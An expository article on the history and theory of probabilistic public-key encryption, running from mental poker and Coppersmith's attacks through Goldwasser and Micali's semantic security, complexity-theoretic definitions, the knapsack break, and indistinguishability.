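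Coppersmith looked at other divisors of $p-1$. If 31 divides $p-1$, a cheater can feasibly compute each card's exponent modulo 31, both before and after encryption. Encryption multiplies all 52 remainders by the same unknown number modulo 31, and he can usually find that number by comparing the two lists. He can then identify every card whose remainder is unique. Coppersmith's formula for the expected number of such cards, $52e^{-51/q}$ for a divisor $q$, gives about 10 for 31 and 49 for a divisor near 1,000. Making all the cards quadratic residues does not prevent this.

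He estimated that for about 87% of randomly chosen primes, $p-1$ has a prime factor between 30 and $10^{12}$, a range in which the computation is feasible. He advised choosing a prime for which $(p-1)/2$ is also prime, as it is for 23, and making every card a residue.

Coppersmith's other attack uses the padding. "THREE OF DIAMONDS" takes up only 136 bits in a standard computer code, and a prime that short would be unsafe, so the players might fill out the numbers with random bits. If the cheater chooses those bits, and they make up half of each number, he can make the square of the first card times the third equal the fourth, modulo $p$. The same relation holds after encryption, whatever the key. He goes through the $52 \times 51 = 2{,}652$ ordered pairs of encrypted cards, multiplying the square of one by the other, until the result matches another card. The match probably identifies three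 cards, and similar relations identify the others, so he can read the whole deck after a few thousand multiplications.

Both attacks depend on careless choices by the players, and Coppersmith did not break a game that followed his advice. But he called the protocol "fairly fragile," because choices that look harmless can make cheating possible. Each repair deals with a known attack, but nobody had proved that a repaired version would hide everything else.

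### From playing cards to encryption

Goldwasser and Micali learned about mental poker in a course on computational number theory that Manuel Blum, their doctoral adviser, taught at Berkeley. The last few lectures were about cryptography. Blum asked his students how a divorcing couple in Boston and San Francisco could toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the dog. Goldwasser and Micali worked on the coin toss and then on mental poker.

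Goldwasser told Rosen (2017), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser*, that Lipton's leak led her and Micali to try to hide all partial information about the cards. She thinks it was Micali who suggested that they needed a yes-or-no question that nobody could answer better than by guessing. During a seminar on another subject, she thought of asking whether a number is a quadratic residue modulo a product of two primes. The 1979 protocol leaks this same property, but the quick test for it needs the prime factors, which the new encoding keeps secret.

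They wrote the name of each card in binary and represented each bit by a random residue or non-residue. "We didn't even realize it was encryption," Goldwasser told Rosen. They also asked the number theorist Derrick Lehmer whether he could tell squares from non-squares. He said he was not a betting man, but that he would bet on a square if the number was small, because many small numbers are perfect squares.

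Blum was away at MIT, so they took the idea to Richard Karp, another Berkeley professor. Karp asked about partial information other than the individual bits. To answer him, they had to define partial information in general, which they did as any function of the card's bits. They proved that anyone who could compute such a function better than by guessing could also recover the bits. In a joint interview with Communications of the ACM, Goldwasser said it was "almost an afterthought" to notice that they had a new public-key encryption scheme. She added that one does not begin by looking for a scheme that satisfies a particular security definition.

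Micali emphasizes the definition more. He told Ibaraki (2016), in *Interview with Silvio Micali*, that deterministic encryption relies on messages being hard to guess, but a deck has only 52 cards. He and Goldwasser decided to make the problem harder and encrypt a single bit. Each bit would need a vast number of possible ciphertexts, the receiver would have to recover the bit from any of them, and an adversary could have only a minute advantage over guessing. Micali said they had this definition for one-bit messages before they looked for a mathematical problem to implement it.

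The two accounts are compatible. In Goldwasser's version too, before she thought of quadratic residues, they knew they needed a question nobody could answer better than by guessing. So a concrete failure came first, then a requirement for a single bit, then a construction that met it, and finally the general definition, for any message and any partial information.

Both were speaking more than thirty years later, but some documents from the time survive. Blum's paper *Coin flipping* cites 1981 work by Micali and Goldwasser as a solution to mental poker without commutative locks. Their Berkeley memorandum of December 1981 was already about public-key encryption. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) begins with encryption and what it should hide, then presents the game as an application. When Goldwasser recalled the title for Rosen, she put poker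 first. The documents fit both accounts, but they don't show the order of the steps within 1981.

### Two encrypted decks

Encrypting the cards still left the problem of dealing them. In the protocol that Goldwasser and Micali published in 1982, each player shuffles and encrypts a complete deck and sends it to the other. Fortune and Merritt give a simplified description:

1. To draw a card, Bob asks Alice a question about every encrypted card in her deck. Her answers let him decrypt one card, and she does not learn which.
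2. Bob removes the same card from his own deck, so that Alice cannot draw it.
3. Alice draws from Bob's deck in the same way.
4. A later check confirms that neither player decrypted more cards than allowed.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that learning even one bit of the other player's hand would be as hard as solving a problem in number theory that appears intractable. Goldwasser explained to Rosen that the proof also had to cover every message a player sees during the deal, in case those messages made the cards easier to read.

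The guarantee made the game much more work to play. Each of the 52 cards needs a six-bit number, so encrypting every bit separately turns a deck into at least 312 large numbers, and the game uses two decks. The 1979 protocol needed only one deck of 52 numbers. Goldwasser said in her talk that the players checked each other at the end by revealing the factors of their moduli, so they need new moduli for the next game.

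The protocol also works only for two players. Each player's deck is missing that player's own hand, so a third player who drew from Bob's deck might get a card that Alice already holds.

With three or more players, a fair deal is possible even against opponents with unlimited computing power, as Bárány and Füredi (1983) showed in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*. Their protocol requires a private channel between every two players, so no single opponent sees all the messages that determine a hand. But Fortune and Merritt point out that any two players who share their information can learn everyone's cards. Yung (1985), in *Cryptoprotocols*, extended the cryptographic approach to many players, but according to Fortune and Merritt, his protocol was complicated and had the same weakness.

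Fortune and Merritt's own protocol allows any number of players, and those who collude learn only each other's hands. A trusted "Card Salesman" shuffles the deck before play and takes no further part. He could work out every hand, so the players have to trust him as they would the manufacturer of a sealed deck.

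## What complexity theory supplied: efficient adversaries, negligible advantage and reductions

A guarantee that holds only against opponents with limited computing power needs exact definitions of that limit and of how much better than guessing an opponent may do. Goldwasser and Micali took most of what they needed from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input.

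### Polynomial time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length $k$ is at most some fixed polynomial in $k$, such as $k^3$. By the early 1970s, this was the usual meaning of "efficient" in complexity theory. Encrypting a $k$-bit number with RSA takes roughly $k^3$ steps, while trying every $k$-bit key takes $2^k$. Doubling the length multiplies $k^3$ by eight but squares $2^k$, so a user who accepts slower encryption can make an exhaustive search impractical.

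An efficient adversary is an attacker limited to polynomial time. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) explains that this limit is deliberately looser for attackers than for users. The users' algorithms run within a fixed polynomial, preferably a small one, but the scheme must withstand attackers whose running time is any polynomial. If encryption takes $k^3$ steps, an attack that takes $k^{30}$ steps still counts as a break. The matrix cipher that Diffie and Hellman called useless fails this test because the attacker needs only about $n^3$ operations.

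Using polynomials to define efficiency is a convention. An algorithm that takes $k^{100}$ steps is efficient by this standard but useless in practice. Goldwasser points out that the security definitions would still make sense if "easy" meant linear time and "hard" meant quadratic time. Polynomials are convenient because an efficient program that runs another efficient program polynomially many times is still efficient. Security proofs use this property repeatedly.

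### Algorithms that toss coins

In 1977 Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published a fast randomized test for prime numbers, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used it to find the primes for RSA. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than the candidate $b$ and compares the Jacobi symbol of $a$ with the remainder of $a^{(b-1)/2}$ modulo $b$. If $b$ is prime, the two always agree. If $b$ is composite, they disagree for at least half of the possible choices of $a$. For $b = 77$ and $a = 2$, the symbol is $-1$ but the remainder is 25, so 77 is not prime. A composite number passes 100 rounds with probability at most $2^{-100}$.

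Cryptography also needs random choices because the attacker knows the programs everyone uses. Without randomness, she could run the key generator herself and get the same private key. Goldreich adds that if honest users can toss coins, the definition must let attackers toss them too.

An attacker who can make random choices has some chance of guessing the private key, so a definition of security can only limit the attacker's probability of success.

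### The security parameter

For any given public key, there is an efficient program that breaks it, namely one with the private key written into it, even if nobody knows how to find that program. Polynomial growth also describes how running time increases with key length, so it has no meaning for a key of one fixed length. A security claim therefore has to cover randomly chosen keys of every length and describe what happens as the length increases.

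Cryptographers express running times and success probabilities as functions of the security parameter $k$, usually a key length. For Goldwasser and Micali, $k$ was the length in bits of each of the two secret primes, so the modulus $3233 = 61 \times 53$ has $k = 6$. They gave $k$ to every algorithm in unary, as a string of $k$ ones, so that a running time polynomial in the length of this input would be polynomial in $k$. In binary, the number 1,024 has only 11 digits, and for large enough $k$ a running time polynomial in the number of digits would be too short even to write out a key.

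### Advantage

An eavesdropper can guess a random bit correctly half the time without looking at the ciphertext. Her advantage is the amount by which her success rate exceeds one half. In Donald Johnson's padding scheme, an eavesdropper who was right in 50.5% of cases would have an advantage of about 0.005. One who is right only 40% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, because she can reverse all her answers and be right 60% of the time.

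Real messages are rarely all equally likely. If 70% of voters choose A, an eavesdropper who always guesses "A" is right 70% of the time without learning anything from the ciphertexts. To separate what the ciphertext reveals from what the eavesdropper already knew, Goldwasser and Micali compared her with someone who always names the most likely answer. In this example, an eavesdropper who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.05.

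### Negligible functions

A secure scheme should leave an efficient adversary with only a negligible advantage. In the standard definition, which Blömer (2006), in *Randomness and Secrecy*, gives, a function $g$ is negligible if for every polynomial $p$ there is some $n_0$ such that

$$g(n) < \frac{1}{p(n)} \quad \text{for all } n > n_0.$$

The condition concerns only what happens eventually, so the values at any particular length can mislead. Compare $k^{-10}$ with $2^{-k}$:

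| $k$ | $k^{-10}$ | $2^{-k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.0 \times 10^{-17}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 128 | $8.5 \times 10^{-22}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-39}$ |
| 1,024 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-309}$ |

At $k = 50$, $k^{-10}$ is smaller than $2^{-k}$. From $k = 59$ onwards, $2^{-k}$ is smaller, and it eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in $k$. The function $k^{-10}$ is not negligible, because it never falls below $1/k^{11}$.

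The distinction matters because attackers can repeat an attack. One that succeeds with probability $k^{-10}$ will probably succeed at least once in $k^{10}$ independent attempts, which is a polynomial number. At $k = 128$, that is $2^{70}$ attempts. If the probability is $2^{-128}$ instead, the chance that at least one of those attempts succeeds is about $2^{-58}$. Goldreich describes a negligible event as one that stays rare however often an efficient adversary repeats the experiment.

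An asymptotic definition does not guarantee security at any particular key length. A scheme that anyone could break at every length up to a million bits would satisfy the definition if the attacker's advantage were negligible beyond that point. Goldwasser warns that a function could meet the definition of one-way and still be feasible to invert on 512-bit inputs.

### Circuits instead of programs

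Complexity theorists usually model a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with one fixed set of instructions for inputs of every length. Goldwasser and Micali saw a problem with modelling attackers this way. Suppose someone proves that every efficient machine $M$ eventually fails, so that breaking the scheme takes at least on the order of $2^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps once the key length $k$ exceeds some length $k_M$ that depends on $M$. The eavesdropper can pick her machine after Alice has published the key. If she picks one whose $k_M$ is larger than Alice's $k$, the theorem is still true but does not protect Alice.

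They therefore modelled attackers as circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length, and its size is the number of gates. In the reordered security claim, for every polynomial $Q$, there is a length beyond which no circuit with fewer than $Q(k)$ gates breaks more than a small share of keys. That length depends on the circuit's size but not on its design. Alice can therefore choose how large an attack to withstand before she knows anything about the attacker's method, although the theorem doesn't specify the length as a number.

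A circuit with the factors of Alice's modulus wired into it would still break her key. But the public key is an input to the circuit, and under the definition a circuit succeeds only if it works for at least a fraction $1/P(k)$ of all keys, for some polynomial $P$. Alice's factors don't help the circuit reach that fraction, because they are no use against keys with other moduli.

Circuits make stronger attackers than Turing machines because each input length can have its own circuit. That circuit can have any useful table for that length built in, even one that would take centuries to compute. A proof of security against circuits therefore needs a stronger assumption. Blömer states two versions of the assumption that RSA is hard to invert, one for circuits and one for Turing machines. Goldwasser and Micali noted that their theorems did not depend on the choice of model, and that essentially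 the same proofs work for Turing machines that toss coins.

### Reductions and hardness assumptions

Goldwasser recalls that when Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared in 1976, hopes were high that complexity theorists would soon prove lower bounds on the work needed to break a cipher. They had not done so by 1984, when Goldwasser and Micali published. Nobody had yet proved that even one natural NP-complete problem (the hardest kind that complexity theorists commonly studied) needs more than linear time, and Goldwasser reported in 2002 that this was still true.

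What cryptographers can prove is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution of a problem believed to be hard. The previous discussion of RSA included a small example, in which anyone who can compute $\phi(n)$ can also factor $n$. For an encryption scheme, the argument usually goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an eavesdropper has an efficient method with an advantage that is not negligible.
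2. Take an instance of the hard problem, such as a number whose status as a quadratic residue is unknown, and use it to build something that looks to her method like an ordinary ciphertext.
3. Run the method on it, many times if necessary with fresh random choices.
4. Convert the answers into a solution of the original problem.

If all of this takes polynomial time, the eavesdropper's method yields an efficient solution to the hard problem. So if the problem has no efficient solution, no such efficient method exists. Unlike checking a scheme against a list of known attacks, this argument also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

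The belief that the problem is hard is called a hardness assumption. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that for large enough $k$, no circuit of polynomial size can decide which numbers with Jacobi symbol $+1$ are quadratic residues, even for a fraction $1/P(k)$ of the moduli that are products of two $k$-bit primes. Their security proof depends on this assumption. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time, and so could also decide quadratic residuosity. The reduction would still be correct against an attacker with such a machine, but its assumption would be false.

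Goldwasser calls such reductions a double-edged sword. If a scheme is secure exactly when factoring is hard, then either the scheme is secure or breaking it gives mathematicians an efficient factoring algorithm.

Goldreich objects to skipping the reduction and simply assuming that a scheme is secure, because this would leave no evidence that any scheme can satisfy the definition. Few people have tried to break a new scheme, while mathematicians have worked on factoring for centuries. In his *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (2019), Goldreich credits *Probabilistic Encryption* with setting the pattern for later work, in which researchers first define what they want and then construct it from a better-understood assumption.

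### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-complete problems looked like the natural source of hardness assumptions. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. An efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp had listed 21 NP-complete problems in 1972. Breaking a public-key scheme belongs to NP, because an attacker who guesses the private key can quickly test it, so no public-key encryption would be secure if P and NP were equal.

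But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient method fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem, but those instances could be extremely rare. Alice generates her key at random, so she needs a problem that is hard on average for the keys her program produces. A method that broke 99% of keys would make a cipher worthless without solving any NP-complete problem. Diffie and Hellman recognised this in 1976 and noted that the proofs linking NP-complete problems to one another do not carry over to typical cases. Goldwasser writes that much of modern cryptography is possible only if P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

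Factoring also has many easy cases. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, so 2 is an obvious factor. The hard cases are products of two large primes of similar length, which a key generator can produce on purpose. Goldwasser and Micali proved that recognizing quadratic residues for any fixed modulus is hard on average if it is hard at all, as a later section explains.

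### The knapsack scheme

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme in 1978 based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. A list of 100 numbers has $2^{100}$ subsets to consider.

Some lists make it easy. In the list 3, 5, 11, 23, 45, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. To make 37, one cannot use 45, must use 23 (since the smaller numbers add up to only 19), and must then use 11 and 3. Merkle and Hellman started from an easy list and disguised it:

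1. Alice picks a secret modulus larger than the sum of the list, say 97, and a secret multiplier, say 31.
2. She multiplies each number by 31 and takes the remainder modulo 97. The results, 93, 58, 50, 34 and 37, are her public key.
3. Bob encrypts the bits 10110 by adding the first, third and fourth public numbers. He sends the total, 177.
4. Alice multiplies 177 by 72, which undoes multiplication by 31 modulo 97. The remainder is 37, and she solves the easy problem to recover 10110.

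An eavesdropper on the Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem sees what looks like a general knapsack problem. Shamir's *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983) described the scheme's security as a major open problem since 1976. His earlier *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* reported a reduction in the scheme's favour, showing that under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure was as difficult as solving general knapsack problems.

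Shamir broke the basic Merkle-Hellman scheme in 1982. Lagarias later proved, in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, that when the ratio of ciphertext length to plaintext length is fixed, a version of the attack runs in polynomial time and fails on at most a fraction $c/n$ of the keys with $n$ numbers, where $c$ is a constant. The assumptions behind Shamir's earlier reduction presumably do not hold for these keys, since otherwise the general problem would be easy too.

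The attack exploits traces of the easy list. Multiplying the public number 93 by 72 gives 6,696, which is 69 times 97 with 3 left over. So 69/93 is very close to 72/97, and the same reasoning shows that 43/58 and 37/50 are too. All these fractions lie between 0.740 and 0.743. The eavesdropper doesn't know the numerators, but she knows that the fractions must be nearly equal. Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* says that Shamir searched for four such numerators with Lenstra's own algorithm, which is efficient when the number of unknown whole numbers is fixed. The numerators give an approximation of 72/97.

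The eavesdropper can decrypt without Alice's own numbers. In this example, any fraction strictly between 23/31 and 49/66 works, such as 95/128. Multiplying the public key by 95 modulo 128 gives 3, 6, 14, 30 and 59, another easy list. The ciphertext 177 becomes $47 = 3 + 14 + 30$, so the message is again 10110.

*Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem. Lenstra wrote his article to correct this. Shamir had solved only knapsacks with this hidden structure, and on the general problem Lenstra's algorithm would be slower than trying every subset. Shamir's attack also applied only to the simplest method Merkle and Hellman had proposed. It therefore gave no reason to think that P equals NP, or that RSA was weak. But it did show that basing a cipher on an NP-complete problem does not guarantee security, because the keys can all come from easy instances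 of the problem.

### The dispute over real key sizes

A reduction from an average-case problem avoids the knapsack scheme's mistake, but it may not help anyone choose a key length. The proof may hold only for sufficiently large keys, and the reduction may be loose, meaning that the solver it produces is far slower or less successful than the attack it starts from. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that theorems and proofs are "often of limited relevance" to the security of real systems and frequently lead to misleading papers, though they accepted that some of the results they examined agreed with common sense.

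Goldwasser and Micali's proof shows how much a loose reduction can matter. Suppose an eavesdropper can tell two 1,000-bit messages apart with an advantage of 1/100. The reduction divides this by five times the message length, leaving an advantage of 1/500,000 in recognising quadratic residues. Turning that into reliable answers by their method takes more than 250 billion runs, or about 8,000 years at one second per run.

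So an attack that takes one second contradicts the assumption only if recognising quadratic residues takes longer than 8,000 years. Suppose recognising them takes 3.8 billion years, the 1978 estimate for factoring a 200-digit number. Dividing that by 250 billion gives a guarantee that the attack takes at least five and a half days. The scheme may be much stronger than the proof guarantees.

Koblitz and Menezes's paper had circulated before its publication, and Goldreich replied in 2006 with an essay called *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. In his 2019 survey, he defends theory on the grounds that an attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for exactly the situations the designer dismissed. The designer can justify only one assumption about the attacker, that her computing power is limited, so defences against particular attacks are not enough. Goldreich accepts that practice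 requires more than theoretical foundations, but argues that without them nobody can properly evaluate a practical proposal.

The knapsack scheme and the unproven RSA padding of 1993 support him on this point, but answering the objection about key sizes requires numbers, which these examples don't provide.

In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others began to supply numbers, in an approach called concrete security. A concrete theorem replaces "polynomial" and "negligible" with the solver's exact running time and success probability, stated in terms of the attacker's. The designer estimates how long the best known algorithm would take to solve the hard problem, then chooses a key long enough to cover the loss in the reduction, so a tighter reduction allows a shorter key. In the example above, guaranteeing security for 100 years would require a modulus for which recognising quadratic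 residues takes 25 trillion years.

The estimate of the problem's difficulty can still be wrong. In 2005 a German team factored a 200-digit modulus, only 27 years after the 1978 estimate.

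## Semantic security: the definition

An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing power can work out nothing about the plaintext from the ciphertext that she could not have worked out without it. Goldwasser and Micali made this definition precise in their 1984 paper by comparing how often she correctly guesses information about the plaintext with and without the ciphertext. Their eavesdropper only listens. She knows the public key and the probability of each message, and she has one ciphertext.

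### Three guessing games

In each game, someone picks a message $m$ at random according to the known probabilities, and the adversary tries to guess $f(m)$. The function $f$ stands for the information she wants, such as the whole message, its first bit or the answer to a yes-or-no question about it.

- Game 1: She guesses $f(m)$ knowing only how the messages are distributed.
- Game 2: She sees a ciphertext of $m$ before she guesses.
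- Game 3: She looks at the public key and chooses $f$ herself. Someone then picks and encrypts $m$, and she guesses $f(m)$ from the ciphertext.

The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary can win Game 3 noticeably more often than the best guesser would win Game 1 with the same $f$.

Suppose 70% of voters in a referendum choose "yes", and let $f(m)$ be the vote. An eavesdropper who is right 70% of the time has gained nothing from the ciphertexts in this game, because always guessing "yes" does as well. If she is right 75% of the time, and stays that accurate as the keys get longer, she has broken the scheme, even though she is still wrong about a quarter of the voters and can't tell which ones.

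Game 3 lets the adversary choose $f$ because some leaks depend on the key. In the textbook RSA example with modulus 3233, the ciphertexts for candidates A and B were even and the one for C was odd. With that key, the answer to "is the ciphertext even?" shows whether the vote was for C, but another key might group the candidates differently. If 20% of voters choose C, the guesser in Game 1, who doesn't see the ciphertext, can be right 80% of the time by always saying yes. The adversary sees the ciphertext and is right every time. She gains no advantage by choosing a question whose answer never changes, because the guesser would always be right too.

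### The formal definition

A message generator is an efficient randomized program that takes the security parameter $k$ and outputs a message $m$. The key generator produces a public encryption algorithm $E$, and $f_E$ is the function the adversary chooses for that key. The baseline is the probability of the function's most likely value:

$$p_E = \max_v \Pr[f_E(m) = v].$$

The adversary is a circuit $C$, which takes $E$ and a ciphertext $c$ of $m$ as input. It beats the baseline for $E$ by more than $1/Q(k)$ if

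$$\Pr[C(E, c) = f_E(m)] > p_E + \frac{1}{Q(k)},$$

where the probability covers both the choice of $m$ and the random bits used in encryption. The scheme is semantically secure if, for every message generator, every choice of functions $f_E$ and all polynomials $P$ and $Q$, the smallest circuit that does this for at least a fraction $1/P(k)$ of the keys grows faster than any polynomial in $k$.

In the referendum, $p_E$ is 0.7. A constant advantage of 0.05 is larger than $1/k$ for every $k$ above 20, so an efficient circuit that keeps this advantage breaks the scheme.

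The baseline also depends on how predictable the messages are. If PINs are random four-digit numbers, the baseline for guessing a whole PIN is 1 in 10,000. If one customer in ten chooses 1234, the baseline rises to 1 in 10, and no encryption scheme can lower it.

### Any messages and any function

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982), the conference version, had a narrower definition. It covered only yes-or-no questions that are easy to answer from the plaintext, and its proof about partial information assumed that all messages were equally likely. The 1984 definition removed both restrictions.

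Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, defends this breadth on practical grounds. It is usually hard, and perhaps impossible, to say which partial information would endanger a particular application, so a scheme meant for every application has to hide all of it. Messages are also rarely random, and the adversary often knows something about them in advance.

Requiring security for every distribution also rules out leaks that considering a single distribution can miss. Suppose an eavesdropper correctly identifies 85% of "yes" votes but only 35% of "no" votes. In the referendum she is right about $595 + 105 = 700$ voters in 1,000, which is no better than always saying "yes". But she does learn something from the ciphertexts, because she says "yes" to 85% of the "yes" votes and only 65% of the "no" votes. If the electorate were evenly split, she would be right 60% of the time against a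 baseline of 50%, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

The function $f$ can even be uncomputable. For example, the message might be a computer program, and $f$ might indicate whether the program ever stops running, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. The adversary still has some probability of guessing correctly, and the definition only requires that the ciphertext not raise that probability noticeably above the baseline.

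Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, objected that a guess is of little use to an adversary who cannot verify it. They proposed allowing only functions whose values someone with the plaintext can efficiently check. But an eavesdropper doesn't have the plaintext, and she can profit from a guess that is right 75% of the time without checking it. Goldwasser and Micali had warned in 1982 that it is dangerous if an adversary understands a message, even if she cannot prove what it says.

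The disagreement does not affect which schemes are secure. Dodis and Ruhl proved that their version is equivalent to indistinguishability, which requires that no efficient adversary can tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, had already proved the same equivalence for unrestricted functions. The restriction mainly makes the proof shorter.

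### The simulation form

Later definitions replace the baseline with a second adversary, often called a simulator, who never sees the ciphertext. In Goldreich's version, for every efficient adversary $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $A'$ such that

$$\Pr[A(e, E_e(X), |X|, h(X)) = f(X)] < \Pr[A'(|X|, h(X)) = f(X)] + \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, $e$ is the public key, $X$ is the message, $|X|$ is its length and $h(X)$ is anything the adversary already knows about it. The inequality must hold for every distribution of messages, all functions $f$ and $h$ with outputs of polynomial length, every positive polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$.

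Both adversaries receive $h(X)$ so that what the eavesdropper knew beforehand doesn't count against the scheme. Suppose half the voters in the referendum live in a district where 95% vote "yes", and the other half in one where 45% do. Overall, 70% still vote "yes". An eavesdropper who knows each voter's district can guess "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, and be right 75% of the time without using any ciphertexts. The simulator also knows the districts and can make the same guesses, so a 75% success rate is not a break in this case.

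$A'$ usually works by running $A$ on a fake ciphertext. It generates a key pair, encrypts a meaningless string of the right length, gives the result to $A$ along with $h(X)$, and outputs $A$'s answer. This works if $A$ cannot distinguish the fake ciphertext from a real one, so the proof depends on indistinguishability. $f$ need not be computable, because $A'$ never computes it.

Vadhan and Rosen's *Private-Key Encryption* (2006) connects the simulation form to the 1984 baseline, in a version without prior information. The adversary does at most negligibly better than the simulator. The simulator receives no information about the particular message, so its best strategy is always to guess the most likely value of $f$.

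Goldreich says that earlier attempts to define security got stuck because they tried to list every property a system should have. In mental poker, for example, a list of what the cards must not reveal would probably have included suit, colour and rank, but the leak Lipton found was whether the number representing a card was a quadratic residue. A definition doesn't need such a list if it compares the real situation with an ideal one in which the adversary has no ciphertext. The scheme fails if she can learn something in the real situation that she couldn't learn in the ideal one, even if nobody had thought to protect that information.

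### Comparison with Shannon's definition

Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with polynomially bounded resources. No public-key scheme can meet Shannon's own definition, because the ciphertext and the public key together determine the plaintext, as Reyzin points out in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*. Semantic security requires only that nobody can extract information about the plaintext in polynomial time.

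Relaxing Shannon's definition without limiting computation does little to shorten the key that the sender and receiver must share. Vadhan and Rosen consider a scheme in which no test can distinguish two messages with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. The number of possible keys must still be at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the number of possible messages. For 1,000-bit messages, allowing an advantage of 1% would shorten the key by only about a seventieth of a bit.

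### Comparison with difficulty of inversion

Semantic security also covers recovery of the whole plaintext, the case where $f(m) = m$. For random PINs, an efficient eavesdropper can recover the PIN with probability only negligibly above 1 in 10,000.

A function can be hard to invert without giving this protection. In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali illustrated their objections to trapdoor functions with a handkerchief over someone's face. The handkerchief hides the person from strangers, but you would still recognize your mother, sister or close friends, and anyone can see the person's height and hair colour.

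### What the definition leaves out

In the simulation form, the simulator receives the length of the message, so a scheme can reveal the length and still be semantically secure. Goldwasser and Micali avoided this leak by assuming that all messages for a given security parameter have the same length. Suppose voters write "yes" or "no" in a standard eight-bit code and encrypt each bit as a separate number. A "yes" becomes 24 numbers and a "no" becomes 16, so an eavesdropper can read every vote by counting the numbers. The voters can prevent this by making all votes the same length before encrypting them. Goldreich notes that a scheme for messages of any length must reveal some information about the length.

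Semantic security also doesn't hide who is communicating. It protects information about the plaintext, which usually doesn't include the receiver's identity. The ciphertext can even help to identify the receiver. If Alice's modulus is 77 and Carol's is 3233, and ciphertexts are remainders modulo the receiver's modulus, then the ciphertext 2790 cannot be for Alice.

Semantic security does not prevent an attacker from altering a message in transit. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme represents 0 by a random quadratic residue and 1 by a random non-residue with Jacobi symbol $+1$, and the public key includes one such non-residue. Multiplying a ciphertext by that number flips the encrypted bit, so an attacker could reverse a yes-or-no vote without learning what it was. With modulus 77 and public non-residue 6, an attacker who intercepts 4, which encrypts 0, can replace it with $4 \times 6 = 24$, which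 decrypts to 1.

Goldwasser and Micali noted that anyone can also multiply the numbers in a ciphertext by random residues, which produces a fresh encryption of the same message. Luby, Micali and Rackoff used this to let two people exchange secret bits fairly. But in a sealed-bid auction, a bidder could submit a disguised copy of a rival's bid. In *Non-malleable cryptography*, Dolev, Dwork and Naor (1991) added the requirement that an adversary who sees a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose plaintext is related to the original plaintext. They named bidding for contracts as an application.

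The definition also assumes that the sender has the right public key. Reyzin describes an attacker who intercepts Alice's key on its way to Bob and substitutes his own, so Bob encrypts his messages with the attacker's key. The definition does not cover an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted, and a later section discusses that attack.

The definition does not cover messages that depend on the secret key, because the message generator receives only the security parameter, not the keys. Suppose someone modifies Goldwasser and Micali's scheme to send any message that is a prime factor of the modulus unencrypted, with a marker. The modified scheme is still semantically secure if the original was, because a generator without the keys will almost never produce one of the factors. But a user who encrypts a backup of her private key would give an eavesdropper everything needed to read all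 her messages.

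## Indistinguishability and the proof that the two definitions agree

Semantic security covers every distribution of messages and every function of the message, so proving it directly for a particular scheme is awkward. Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper also contains a simpler definition, which they called polynomial security and most cryptographers now call indistinguishability. A scheme has this property if no efficient adversary can tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts, even when the adversary picks both messages.

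### A game with two messages

1. Alice generates a key pair, and the adversary reads the public key $E$.
2. The adversary names two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. Alice tosses a fair coin to choose $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, and gives the adversary a ciphertext $c$ of $m_b$.
4. The adversary says whether $b$ is 0 or 1.

The adversary can win half the time by guessing. The scheme has indistinguishability if, for every efficient adversary $T$, every polynomial $Q$ and all sufficiently large $k$,

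$$\Pr[T(E, m_0, m_1, c) = b] < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{Q(k)}.$$

*Defining security of cryptographic primitives* calls the game find-then-guess. The messages must have equal length because otherwise the length of the ciphertext could reveal which one was encrypted.

An adversary can always win this game against a deterministic public-key scheme. With the textbook RSA key from the earlier example, she chooses the votes 65 and 66, encrypts each one herself, and checks which result matches the ciphertext she receives.

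In 1984 Goldwasser and Micali split the adversary into two circuits. A "message-finder" reads the public key and outputs two messages, and a "line-tapper" reads a ciphertext and outputs 0 or 1. They measured success by the gap between how often the line-tapper outputs 1 for each message. If it outputs 1 for 90% of encrypted "yes" votes and 60% of encrypted "no" votes, the gap is 0.3. An adversary who guesses "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 0 is then correct $(90 + 40)/2 = 65\%$ of the time. In general, the probability of guessing correctly is one half plus half the gap.

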